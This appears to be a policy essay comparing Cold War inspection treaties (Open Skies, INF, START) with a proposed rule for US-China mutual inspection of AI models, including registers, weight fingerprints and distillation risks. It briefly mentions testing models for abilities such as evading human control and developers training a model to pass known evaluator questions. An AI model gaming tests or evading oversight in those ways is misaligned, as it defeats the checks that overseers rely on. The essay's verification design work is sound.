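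The exit could also look unfair from the American side. Before it took effect, 16 retired European commanders and defence ministers warned that Russia would still be able to observe American forces in Europe, while the United States would have no flights over Russia.

Russia put its proposal to the treaty's commission on 11 December 2020, and the members were to discuss it in late January. On 22 December Russia said it would begin to withdraw unless they accepted the proposal by 1 January. Sixteen European governments rejected the deadline but offered to keep talking. On 15 January 2021 Russia announced that it would start the withdrawal procedure. Its Foreign Ministry said that the American exit had upset the balance of interests among the members (The Moscow Times, 2021).

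Graef doubts that Russia was mainly worried about secrets, because American satellites could take pictures that were as good or better. He thinks Russia cared more about its standing relative to the United States. This is plausible, but the complaint still had some basis. Under the original bargain, the United States had to open its own territory to receive the images. If its allies passed them on, the United States would get them without opening its territory.

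A promise not to share images would also have been almost impossible to check. Crews developed film with both sides present, but anyone could secretly copy a digital file. Graef suggested that the members make a public promise anyway, since it would have had political value.

For a few months, Russian officials said they could reconsider leaving if Washington clearly committed to returning, though they refused to make a return any easier than the treaty required. As a candidate, Joe Biden had condemned the US withdrawal, but his administration told Russia on 27 May 2021 that it would not rejoin. Russia gave formal notice three weeks later and left on 18 December 2021 (Graef, *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*).

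### Open Skies without its largest members

The quotas remained in place after the American exit. On 5 October 2020, before the exit took effect, the members agreed on a distribution for 2021 in which Russia moved its flights over the United States, about six a year, to Europe. Russia kept its total quota of 42 and had room for the extra flights because it had not been using its full allowance over most European countries.

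Aircraft were harder to replace. American planes could fly more than 6,000 kilometres and had made most of the Siberian flights from Ulan-Ude. The Swedish and Romanian aircraft that European members relied on could fly less than 3,000. Without American planes, Europeans would have had to shorten their Siberian flights, arrange to refuel, or borrow a Russian aircraft.

Russia's departure removed the main reason for flying. Canada, for instance, had made more than half of its flights over Russia and Belarus. In October 2021 the members failed to agree on quotas for 2022. At the time, some states were still requesting flights over Russia, and Russia was refusing them.

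The treaty remains in force between 32 states, according to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*, and they held a review conference in October 2025. According to a government report to the Bundestag, Germany took part in twelve observation and training flights that year. It led eight of them, seven over NATO countries including Norway, Canada, France and Romania, and one over Georgia. Allies that once agreed not to fly over each other now do so regularly, so the flights probably serve more to keep crews trained than to reassure neighbours.

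Belarus is still a member of Open Skies but cannot take part. It had relied on Russian aircraft and airfields, and Russia dissolved their joint group in June 2021. In October 2025 a Belarusian diplomat said that Germany and Romania had refused to discuss leasing an aircraft, according to *MFA* (2025), a report by the state news agency BelTA. He also said that the US and Russian withdrawals had reduced the treaty's area by 80 per cent. Standard area figures put the reduction at about 60 per cent, and it reaches 80 only if Canada and Greenland are left out.

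In November 2026 European officials told the *Financial Times* that they were willing to discuss reviving Cold War arrangements for preventing conflict, and the newspaper gave Open Skies as an example, according to the Russian agency RIA Novosti (2026). Officials have not yet published a proposal for new quotas.

### Votkinsk without Magna

The INF Treaty allowed American inspectors to watch the gates at Votkinsk only until 2001, but they stayed until December 2009 under START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991. START provided for permanent monitors at plants that made long-range missiles for mobile launchers, as Votkinsk did. The US State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* let each side keep a list of up to 300 approved monitors, from which it chose the team at the gates. Unlike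 the INF Treaty, START also allowed inspectors to go straight from one site to the next.

The exchange at the factories became less even. Votkinsk kept making new missiles, and the Americans could check them as they left the plant. The United States was not making mobile missiles, and by 2009 no Russian team was watching an American factory. Russian officials called the arrangement one-sided, and in practice it was. The INF negotiators had dealt with the same problem by giving Soviet inspectors the right to a post at Magna in Utah, but that right expired with the other INF inspections.

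START ended in December 2009, and the American team went home. New START, which took effect in February 2011, had no permanent monitors, but each side had to announce in advance when a new solid-fuelled missile would leave the factory. Each side could also make 18 inspections a year, and both had the same limits of 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The disarmament campaign ICAN (2026) says that Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev saw the treaty as a temporary way to keep verification going until they could negotiate deeper cuts, which never followed.

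The United States thus gave up its permanent monitoring of Russian missile production and got a rule that applied equally to both sides. An announcement that a new missile has been produced is weaker evidence than an inspector at the factory gate, but inspectors could later look for the missile at a base.

The two governments stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors from its bases. It said Western restrictions on flights and visas kept its own inspectors from travelling, so resuming inspections would favour the United States. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

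### The 9M729 missile

The INF dispute arose years after the right to make quota inspections ended in 2001. According to American intelligence, Russia had probably begun developing the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, by the mid-2000s. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of violating the treaty in July 2014.

The accusation depended on two kinds of test. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile at long range from a fixed launcher if it planned to deploy the missile on ships or aircraft. Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each test could look legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. The Congressional Research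 Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* sets out this evidence and Russia's replies.

Russia did not acknowledge the existence of the 9M729 missile until after the United States published its name in late 2017. Russia said the missile was an improved version of a permitted one, and that its longest test flight had covered less than 480 kilometres.

Russia also accused the United States of violating the treaty. Its main charge was that the Mk-41 launchers at the American missile-defence base in Romania could fire cruise missiles, as launchers of this type do on American ships. It also objected to the target missiles the United States used in missile-defence tests, and to armed drones, which it said met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. The United States rejected all three charges.

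In January 2019 Russian diplomats offered to display the 9M729 missile and show that it could not fly to a forbidden range, in exchange for the United States showing that its launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. Washington refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile and its launchers. A government that believes the other side is cheating has little reason to accept a matching inspection, because accepting would treat both accusations as equally serious.

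Russia then showed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign military attachés. No American or NATO officials attended, and American officials said the canister could not prove how far the missile flew.

That objection also applies to the old quota inspections. Inspectors with measuring tapes could have shown that a new missile was at a base, but not how far it could fly. They could also have visited only the sites on the treaty's lists, and Russia could have kept the 9M729 somewhere else. Still, an inspection at the right base might have ended years of argument about whether the missile existed. Two meetings of the treaty's Special Verification Commission, in 2016 and 2017, did not settle the dispute. Both countries suspended the treaty on 2 February 2019, and it ended six months later.

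### Unequal bargains, violations and hostility

An unequal number of visits did not by itself break either treaty. The United States made more flights over Russia than it received throughout the time both were members of Open Skies, and Russia could have claimed more. Ryzhkov's complaints in 2020 were about closed territories, altitudes and aircraft.

Votkinsk is the clearest case of an exchange that became uneven. American inspectors had access to a working factory there, while Russian inspectors no longer had access to anything comparable. When the old treaty expired, the two governments agreed on a more equal rule, and neither had to withdraw.

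Unequal access also explains much of Russia's withdrawal from Open Skies. Russian officials had supported the treaty until the American exit, and they waited for Biden's answer on rejoining before giving formal notice. But hostility made the problem much harder to solve. Russia set a ten-day deadline over the new year instead of waiting for the January meeting, and it did not trust America's allies to keep the images from the United States.

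The 2018 shutdown of Open Skies flights resulted from the conflict between Russia and Georgia and had little to do with the number of flights. New START's inspections also stopped mainly because of hostility. Russia complained about travel restrictions, which created a real inequality if its inspectors could not get to the United States, but those restrictions resulted from the war in Ukraine.

In the INF case, the evidence points most strongly to a Russian violation. Two American administrations with very different views of arms control both concluded that Russia's 9M729 missile broke the treaty, and NATO called on Russia to return to compliance. Much of the intelligence remains secret, so outsiders cannot fully check it. Washington and Moscow had also both complained that the treaty did not bind China, which gave each a reason to want to leave it. More inspections would not have resolved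 that complaint, because it was about the limits on missiles.

The American withdrawal from Open Skies is the hardest to classify. Russia did restrict flights, and the Biden administration cited its violations when it declined to rejoin. Yet the European members faced the same restrictions and stayed. American officials also pointed to Russia's INF violation and its invasions of Georgia and Ukraine as signs that it had given up on cooperation, and Open Skies was the third arms-control agreement that Donald Trump had left. Hostility therefore seems to have mattered more than the restrictions. Russian officials said that Washington had decided to leave first and looked for violations afterwards. The public record does not prove that, but Russia relaxed its limit over Kaliningrad in February 2020, and the United States still decided to withdraw three months later.

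## What rule for mutual access to AI models do the treaties suggest?

The two treaties suggest a rule of one visit for every model a country declares, plus a small equal quota of visits to models the inspectors choose. Researchers have published detailed plans for checking AI agreements, but they have written more about how to inspect than about how many visits each side should accept. The United States and China opened official talks on AI in 2026, but nothing they have announced would let either government examine the other's models.

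### The talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts. The Chinese commerce ministry said the first session took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Xi then paid a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists two results for AI: a dialogue on its risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

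These announcements left a lot unsettled. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as one page long and light on details. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was also unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

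Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump also spoke of "minimum guardrails" but said they had not discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). News reports from Shenzhen do not mention a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the November round took place as planned. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

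Sharing test methods is much less than model access, since each government could learn how the other tests its models without seeing any results. The politics were also difficult. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. At the summit, Trump opposed global rules for AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

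Still, both governments say they want reciprocity. Bessent used the word in his speech of 10 November, which *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes, and so did the Chinese foreign ministry in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The INF and Open Skies negotiators also wanted reciprocity, and they found that it could mean equal numbers of visits, visits in proportion to what each side had, or Soviet monitoring of a factory in Utah in exchange for American monitoring of one in Votkinsk.

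The two countries could sensibly start by sharing test methods. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that methods of testing models for dangerous new abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control, are among the most valuable things they could share. Starting there would follow the order Kennedy and Macmillan wanted in 1963, when they asked to settle how an inspection would work before fixing the number of inspections.

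### Existing proposals for AI inspections

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by twelve American, European and Chinese authors (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper turns broad goals into concrete, checkable claims, then discusses three ways to check them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Access sessions would presumably count as oversight. Shih, Song and colleagues are cautious about how soon any of this could work, because the mechanisms differ in maturity and still need testing with public authorities and companies.

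Other researchers agree that the tools are unfinished. Baker (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concludes that states would need significant further research before they could confidently check rules on large-scale AI development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that inspectors could visit data centres now, but that visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a scheme for auditing AI companies. The scheme's highest level, which its creators considered not yet feasible, combines short-notice visits with destructive tests of chips and constant monitoring for deception. A surprise visit to run agreed tests on one model would be much easier.

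*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) and similar studies mostly treat verification as a technical problem and give less attention to how unequal parties would divide inspections. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) states that it does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. It adds that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may cause trouble before the technical limits do.

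*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most complete draft treaty. It would ban training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors would have to be in a monitored facility. Governments would use intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections to find undeclared chips.

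This draft has no yearly quota. Inspectors would watch every declared facility continuously, so the country with more data centres would host more inspectors. That amounts to a proportional rule with full coverage. The draft makes an exception for sensitive sites, such as military data centres, where foreign inspectors might get less physical access and rely more on automatic monitoring. Scher and colleagues admit that different treatment might make the agreement look unfair and so less likely to survive. The INF negotiators faced a similar difficulty, but their exception covered only SS-25 bases that had never held SS-20s. The Americans could ask for garage roofs to be opened there but could not go in.

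*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a more lopsided arrangement. In one scenario, an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, and the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. China fears that the Americans will use the system to develop far more capable ones, and threatens war. The two governments then agree that China may check that American development is moving slowly. Most of the monitoring is of the United States, because China has few chips to monitor. China might also receive economic benefits or access to the previous generation of American models.

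The United States accepts these terms in the story because the alternative may be a nuclear war. In ordinary times it would want something in return. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept limits on the pace of AI that leave it permanently in second place, so China would object to a deal built around one leader. A rule for ordinary times therefore needs to give both countries something to inspect and the same right to choose.

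### A rule made from treaty parts

Under the INF Treaty, most visits followed from what each side had declared, and each side also had an equal quota of surprise visits. The same structure would suit mutual access to AI models. What follows is an inference from how the treaties worked, not a summary of anyone's proposal.

Let $n_j$ be the number of models that country *j* newly declares in a year, and let *q* be a quota that is the same for both countries. The number of access sessions that country *j* must accept is

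$$S_j=n_j+q$$

An access session is one visit by foreign evaluators to one declared model, with the depth, duration and tools fixed in advance. Each part of the rule has a precedent:

| Part of the rule | Precedent |
|---|---|
| Each country registers every model above an agreed threshold | INF lists of missiles and sites |
| Each newly declared model receives one session | INF baseline and elimination inspections |
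| Each country may request *q* more sessions a year, on models it picks | INF short-notice inspections |
| No country may request more sessions than it accepts | Open Skies limit on active quotas |
| Both countries get the same depth, tools and results | Open Skies sensor limits and shared images |
| The agreement names a substitute where one side has no counterpart | The Soviet post at Magna |
| Last year's *q* applies if talks fail | Open Skies rule for yearly quotas |

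The threshold for the register could be the amount of computing used in training, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about $4\times10^{24}$ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about $5\times10^{24}$, so a threshold of $10^{24}$ would include models well below the most advanced. A higher threshold would shorten both lists, perhaps by different amounts, and governments would probably argue about it as NATO and the Warsaw Pact argued about bases and regiments. The register also needs some outside check. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that an agreement could require data centres to produce logs of how operators have used their computers, which inspectors could compare with the declared training runs.

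Automatic and requested sessions serve different purposes. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which has scored 31 arms control agreements on the strength of their verification, treats whether inspections are automatic or only on request as a separate feature. Automatic sessions ensure that evaluators see every declared model once. But the developer knows in advance when the evaluators are coming and can prepare, as the hosts of INF elimination inspections could.

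Requested sessions cover what happens afterwards. According to Scher and Thiergart, AI developers often change a model between the version that outside evaluators test and the version they release. An evaluator who can return without much warning, and choose which model to see, has a chance of noticing. The INF rule that hosts had to stop removing missiles an hour after learning the site also has a natural equivalent. A requested session could go like this:

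1. The visiting government names a model, and the host must immediately preserve a copy of it.
2. The host computes a fingerprint of the copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, and both sides compare it with the register.
3. The evaluators run the agreed tests on the host's computers while the host's staff watch.
4. Both teams sign a report of the results, and each keeps a copy.

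If the fingerprint changed, the evaluators would know that they were testing something new, but this would not prove a violation, since developers update models for ordinary reasons. It is harder to be sure that the host computed the fingerprint honestly and that the model in the room is the one that customers or the army use. Scher and Thiergart describe how sealed areas inside a chip could run only software that both sides have approved and confirm which model was running. They think the method is nearly ready in principle, but doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a government.

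### Equal depth, substitutes and failed talks

Equal numbers of inspections would mean little if one government received a model's weights and the other received only its answers. Open Skies dealt with a similar problem by defining each sensor. Testing a model on the host's computers resembles the treaty's "taxi option", under which the host supplied an aircraft that had to meet a minimum standard. An AI agreement would need similar minimums for the computing power, time and number of attempts allowed for each test.

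During a session, the developer also wants to protect the weights, and the evaluators want to protect their questions, because a developer who knew them could train the model to pass. An article in Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to another without revealing the data. Until such methods work on large models and can withstand hostile governments, the safest first sessions would probably be black-box, with some grey-box information where a test needs it.

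The final report should list scores and observations, as INF reports listed missile counts, without a verdict on safety. Two governments are more likely to agree that a model solved 14 of 20 tasks than that it is dangerous. INF inspectors could compare neutron readings with a reference both sides accepted, but AI evaluators have no measurement that experts would accept as equally conclusive, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

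Substitutes matter when a session is worth much less to one side. Suppose one country's developers publish their models' weights and the other's keep theirs secret. The second country would learn little from a white-box session on a published model that it couldn't learn by downloading it, while the first could learn a great deal from a session on a secret model. To compensate, the agreement could give the second country a session on the first country's next model before its release, or access to the published model's training records. The treaties suggest naming the substitute before the exchange begins and keeping it for as long as the access it balances. The Soviet right to a post at Magna, by contrast, expired years before the Americans left Votkinsk.

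The registers already determine $n_j$, so the governments only have to agree on *q*. If talks fail, last year's *q* continues. Open Skies had a similar rule, but it did not keep the quota flights going in 2018. An AI agreement should therefore let sessions continue at the old number without a new vote. If only two governments took part, a quarrel between other members at least could not disrupt the agreement.

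### An example with 24 models and 8

Suppose that in the first year country A declares 24 models and country B declares 8, all new to the register. In this invented example, with *q* = 6, A must accept 24 + 6 = 30 sessions and B must accept 8 + 6 = 14. Evaluators see every model once and can then return to a quarter of A's models and three quarters of B's.

B conducts 30 sessions and accepts only 14. If the limit on requests covered all sessions, as the Open Skies limit covered all flights, B could conduct no more than 14 and would get no session on at least ten of A's models. The limit therefore has to apply to the quota alone. If B decides to accept only four requested sessions, it may request only four, but it still gets one session on each new model that A declares.

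The numbers fall in later years. If each country replaces half its models every year, A declares 12 new ones and B declares 4. A then owes 18 sessions and B owes 10. The table compares this rule with an equal rule and a proportional rule that use the same total number of sessions. It assumes that evaluators see as many different models as they can before returning to any.

| Year and rule | Owed by A | Owed by B | A's models covered | B's models covered |
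|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, equal | 22 | 22 | 92% | 100% |
| First year, proportional | 33 | 11 | 100% | 100% |
| First year, combined | 30 | 14 | 100% | 100% |
| Later year, equal | 14 | 14 | 58% | 100% |
| Later year, proportional | 21 | 7 | 88% | 88% |
| Later year, combined | 18 | 10 | 75% | 100% |

In a later year, A would host four more sessions under the combined rule than under an equal rule, and three fewer than under a proportional one. Every entry on B's register would get at least one session, but a quarter of A's would get none, so a government that cares most about equal coverage would prefer the proportional rule.

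The combined rule has the advantage of adding sessions when a party declares more new models. If A declared 20 new models in a later year instead of 12, an equal quota of 14 sessions could not cover them all. Under the combined rule, A would have to allow eight more sessions, without negotiation. A proportional quota would also grow with the register, but evaluators would have to decide whether to use it on new models or old ones.

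The rule also discourages a country from padding its list, because each extra entry brings an extra session. But it makes leaving a model out more tempting, since that avoids a session as well as keeping the model secret. The outside check on the register is therefore more important than it would be under an equal quota.

### What the larger programme would have to accept

Whatever the value of *q*, A owes more sessions than B, and the gap equals the difference in their numbers of new models, which is 16 in the first year and 8 in each later year. If a session lasts two weeks, A's developers would host 60 weeks of visits in the first year and B's would host 28. A's developers would therefore have a foreign team present almost all the time, and sometimes two.

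Sending evaluators, by contrast, would be a heavier burden for B. With five people on a team, B would need to supply 300 person-weeks of work in the first year, or between six and seven full-time evaluators, before counting travel and preparation. A would need about three. A small programme may struggle to spare that many people who are qualified to test advanced models. Under the CFE Treaty, some small members gave up inspections in return for places on American teams, but a country with one rival and no partners could not do that.

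A's sessions might also be concentrated at a few companies. If three developers had built all 24 models in equal numbers, each would host about ten sessions in the first year. The INF treaty allowed no more than half of a year's surprise visits to take place in any one basing country. A similar limit would let evaluators hold at most three of the six requested sessions at one company.

The INF record suggests that the country with the larger programme can accept this kind of imbalance. By May 1991 American teams had made about 1.7 times as many inspections as Soviet teams, compared with ratios of 2.1 in the first year of the example and 1.8 afterwards. But the extra visits to Soviet bases mostly ended once the missiles were gone, whereas new models would keep appearing every year. The United States would probably be country A, in the Soviet Union's position in 1988, and its government has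 so far emphasised keeping its lead.

### Choosing a smaller quota

Negotiators could make the exchange less intrusive by lowering *q*. The table shows the effect in the first year, when evaluators also see every model once. The last two columns show how much of each register the requested sessions can cover.

| *q* | Owed by A | Owed by B | Ratio | A's models revisited | B's models revisited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
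| 0 | 24 | 8 | 3.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 26 | 10 | 2.6 | 8% | 25% |
| 4 | 28 | 12 | 2.3 | 17% | 50% |
| 6 | 30 | 14 | 2.1 | 25% | 75% |
| 8 | 32 | 16 | 2.0 | 33% | 100% |

A smaller quota cuts the same number of sessions for both countries, but it makes the exchange look more uneven and weakens the surprise checks. If A had secretly altered three of its models, random visits would have a 60 per cent chance of reaching at least one of them with *q* = 6, but only 24 per cent with *q* = 2, according to the detection formula used for INF sites. If B had altered three of its models, the chances would be 100 per cent with *q* = 6 and 64 per cent with *q* = 2.

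Setting *q* too high would also expose B more than A. If *q* were eight, A's evaluators could return to every model B has, while 16 of A's models would not get a second visit. A quota of two to four might be a reasonable start, since it would let both governments try the procedure on a few models before they expose more. The INF quota shrank as the parties destroyed their missiles, but a quota for AI models might have to grow if the first sessions went well and the registers became longer.

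### Evaluators inside the companies

Governments could not promise these sessions without the cooperation of the companies that build the models. Some developers have become more open to outside checks. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing the most advanced AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Two companies have since let outside evaluators work with them for long periods.

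In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

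In mid-November OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The American inspectors at Votkinsk had almost the opposite kind of access. From the factory gates, they learned what came out but very little about how the Soviets made it. METR's six staff at Anthropic are inside and can learn much more about the work. Their access is closer to that of the American nuclear regulator, which places two resident inspectors in every commercial nuclear power plant, as Scher and colleagues note in their draft treaty. Those inspectors answer to the plant's own government, though, rather than to a rival one as the team at Votkinsk did.

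The embedded evaluators are therefore good evidence that developers can work with outsiders who have extensive access, but much weaker evidence that developers would admit a foreign government. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR, and evaluators from a rival state would probably get less still, which is another reason to begin with black-box sessions. The terms on publication are more encouraging. Both companies kept a right to remove confidential details, but Anthropic expressly gave up a veto over METR's reports. Governments could avoid many disputes about redactions by agreeing in advance on a list of what a report may contain, as the INF protocol did.

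Embedded evaluators could also reduce the testing that the foreign team does in the automatic sessions. They could run the full set of tests on each new model, and the foreign team could then repeat a few tests of its own choice. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating some tests in this way to check results that developers report themselves. The foreign team would see less of the model but could still catch a false report.

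This would be reciprocal only if China had evaluators in a similar position. Asia Society says that Beijing has no body with clear authority to evaluate the most advanced AI, and that each side needs a counterpart. The agreement would have to name a Chinese body for the job or, until one exists, give the American team longer sessions to run the full tests itself.

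## Where does the comparison with AI models break down?

Allowing one visit for every declared model, plus a small equal quota, treats a model much like a missile base. But unlike a base, which stays in one place, a model has no fixed boundaries. Its answers can help a rival train another model, while an inspector's measurements of a missile are not enough to build one. Under an AI agreement, evidence from outside would also be weaker, there would always be something left to inspect, and private companies would host the inspections.

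### What counts as one model

A developer can turn one model into several much more easily than the Soviet Union could have turned the base at Rechitsa into three. After the main training run, the developer usually *fine-tunes* the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. It may then release a small version, a more powerful version and one for programmers, and run identical copies of each on thousands of machines.

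The copies need not cause trouble, since identical weights have the same fingerprint and can share one entry in the register. Versions are harder to count. The NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names at least eight members of OpenAI's GPT-5 family, including GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.1 Codex. A register could reasonably list these as one model or as eight.

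*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes Anthropic's Fable 5 as a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. The American government lifted its export controls on Fable 5 but still restricts Mythos 5 to approved American users. Evaluators who had access only to Fable 5 would learn how well the safeguards worked, but much less about what the model could do without them.

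Under the combined rule, a country owes fewer sessions if its list is shorter. In the example where country A has 24 models and country B has 8, suppose A grouped its models into eight families of three. With a quota of six, A would owe 14 sessions in the first year, the same as B, instead of 30, without removing or hiding any models. Governments made a similar choice under the CFE Treaty when they counted battalions as part of a brigade.

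Counting by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, would remove some of this choice. Daley defends it as a near-term measure. A large training run needs chips, power and coordination, so it is fairly visible, and it leaves evidence before the model is finished.

But any compute threshold soon becomes outdated. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the compute behind the most advanced models has doubled about every six months. If that continued, the largest training runs in three years would use 64 times as much compute as today's, and a threshold set at today's level would fill the register with ordinary models. Better training methods create the opposite problem, because they let a developer reach a given ability with less compute and stay under the threshold. Daley adds that some models gain new abilities by reasoning for longer before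 they answer, which requires no new training run.

Fine-tuning also makes models hard to count. A model might take $10^{25}$ operations to train and another $10^{22}$, a thousandth as much, to fine-tune. A register that counts all the compute behind a model would list every minor variant, while one that counts only the new compute would list none of them, even a variant that has lost its safeguards. The figures would also come from the developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on self-reported compute, with no independent way to check it.

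The alternative is to count by deployment, adding a model to the register when people outside the company can use it. That is much easier to observe, but it leaves out models that a developer keeps to itself, which may be the ones a rival most wants to examine. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would not release Mythos publicly and gave it to selected organisations instead, so a register of public releases would have missed it.

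No government could declare every variant of an open model, because anyone can download the weights. MacCarthy and Schonander note that users can modify open models without the developer's knowledge, and that almost all Chinese models are open.

A workable compromise might be to register every large training run, released or not, and to list the developer's own variants under it. Evaluators would choose the variant when they arrived. Grouping variants would still reduce the number of visits, but it would no longer prevent evaluators from inspecting some of them. The governments would have to revise the size threshold for registration every year, and each would probably favour a threshold that shortened its own list.

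### What a session can give away

INF inspectors could weigh a missile and measure it from the outside, but they had no right to examine its warhead or guidance system. Inspectors of an AI model would be examining the same thing a competitor would like to have. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on another's answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones, but they can also do it with a rival's.

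American companies and agencies accuse Chinese developers of training on American models' answers on a huge scale. According to the joint advisory, DeepSeek had done this since at least late 2024 to train its V3 and R1 models, and Alibaba and MiniMax did much the same in late 2025. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek copied by mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, months after R1 came out. Either part of the list concerns later versions of DeepSeek's models, or the dates are wrong.

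The figures for 2026 are more detailed. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes further campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gives numbers for five of them.

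| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The periods differ, so the totals exaggerate some of the gaps. DeepSeek's daily rate was about half of Alibaba's.

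China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, Xinhua reports in *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry said that distillation is a normal and neutral technique and that some American companies have disclosed that they distil Chinese models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers also now build products on Chinese open models. But developers publish open models for others to use, whereas Anthropic complains of false identities and stolen payment cards.

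The most disputed case is Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July 2026, White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of stealing American technology, and officials said the company had covertly distilled Fable 5. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that several experts objected to the lack of evidence and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. A Moonshot employee joked that the company must have trained K3 in 15 days, since Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July.

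The joke omits that Anthropic had first released Fable 5 on 9 June, then withdrew it after an export order three days later. Even so, the time was too short for Fable's answers to have shaped K3's main training run. Moonshot could have added them during fine-tuning, as the September advisory implies when it says that K3 used a significant amount of Fable data. There is little public evidence for this, and Anthropic's own account of Moonshot is mostly about Anthropic's older Opus models.

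Who is right about K3 or copyright matters less for an access agreement than how much training material a visiting team could take home. Both governments have to consider this because both accept that one model's answers can be used to train another.

The sessions would produce few answers compared with Alibaba's campaign. If each session allowed 2,000 questions, country B's 30 sessions in the first year of the example would produce 60,000 answers. At its peak of nearly three million exchanges a day, Alibaba's campaign collected that many in about half an hour.

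But copying a narrow skill may take very few answers. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-$K$ Censored API Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,000 worked solutions from a small model trained on school mathematics were enough to pass on 96 per cent of its mathematical ability. The most advanced models would be much harder to copy. Anthropic does not give a minimum number of exchanges for this, but it reports from its own research that distillation gives a significant boost with fewer than these campaigns collected.

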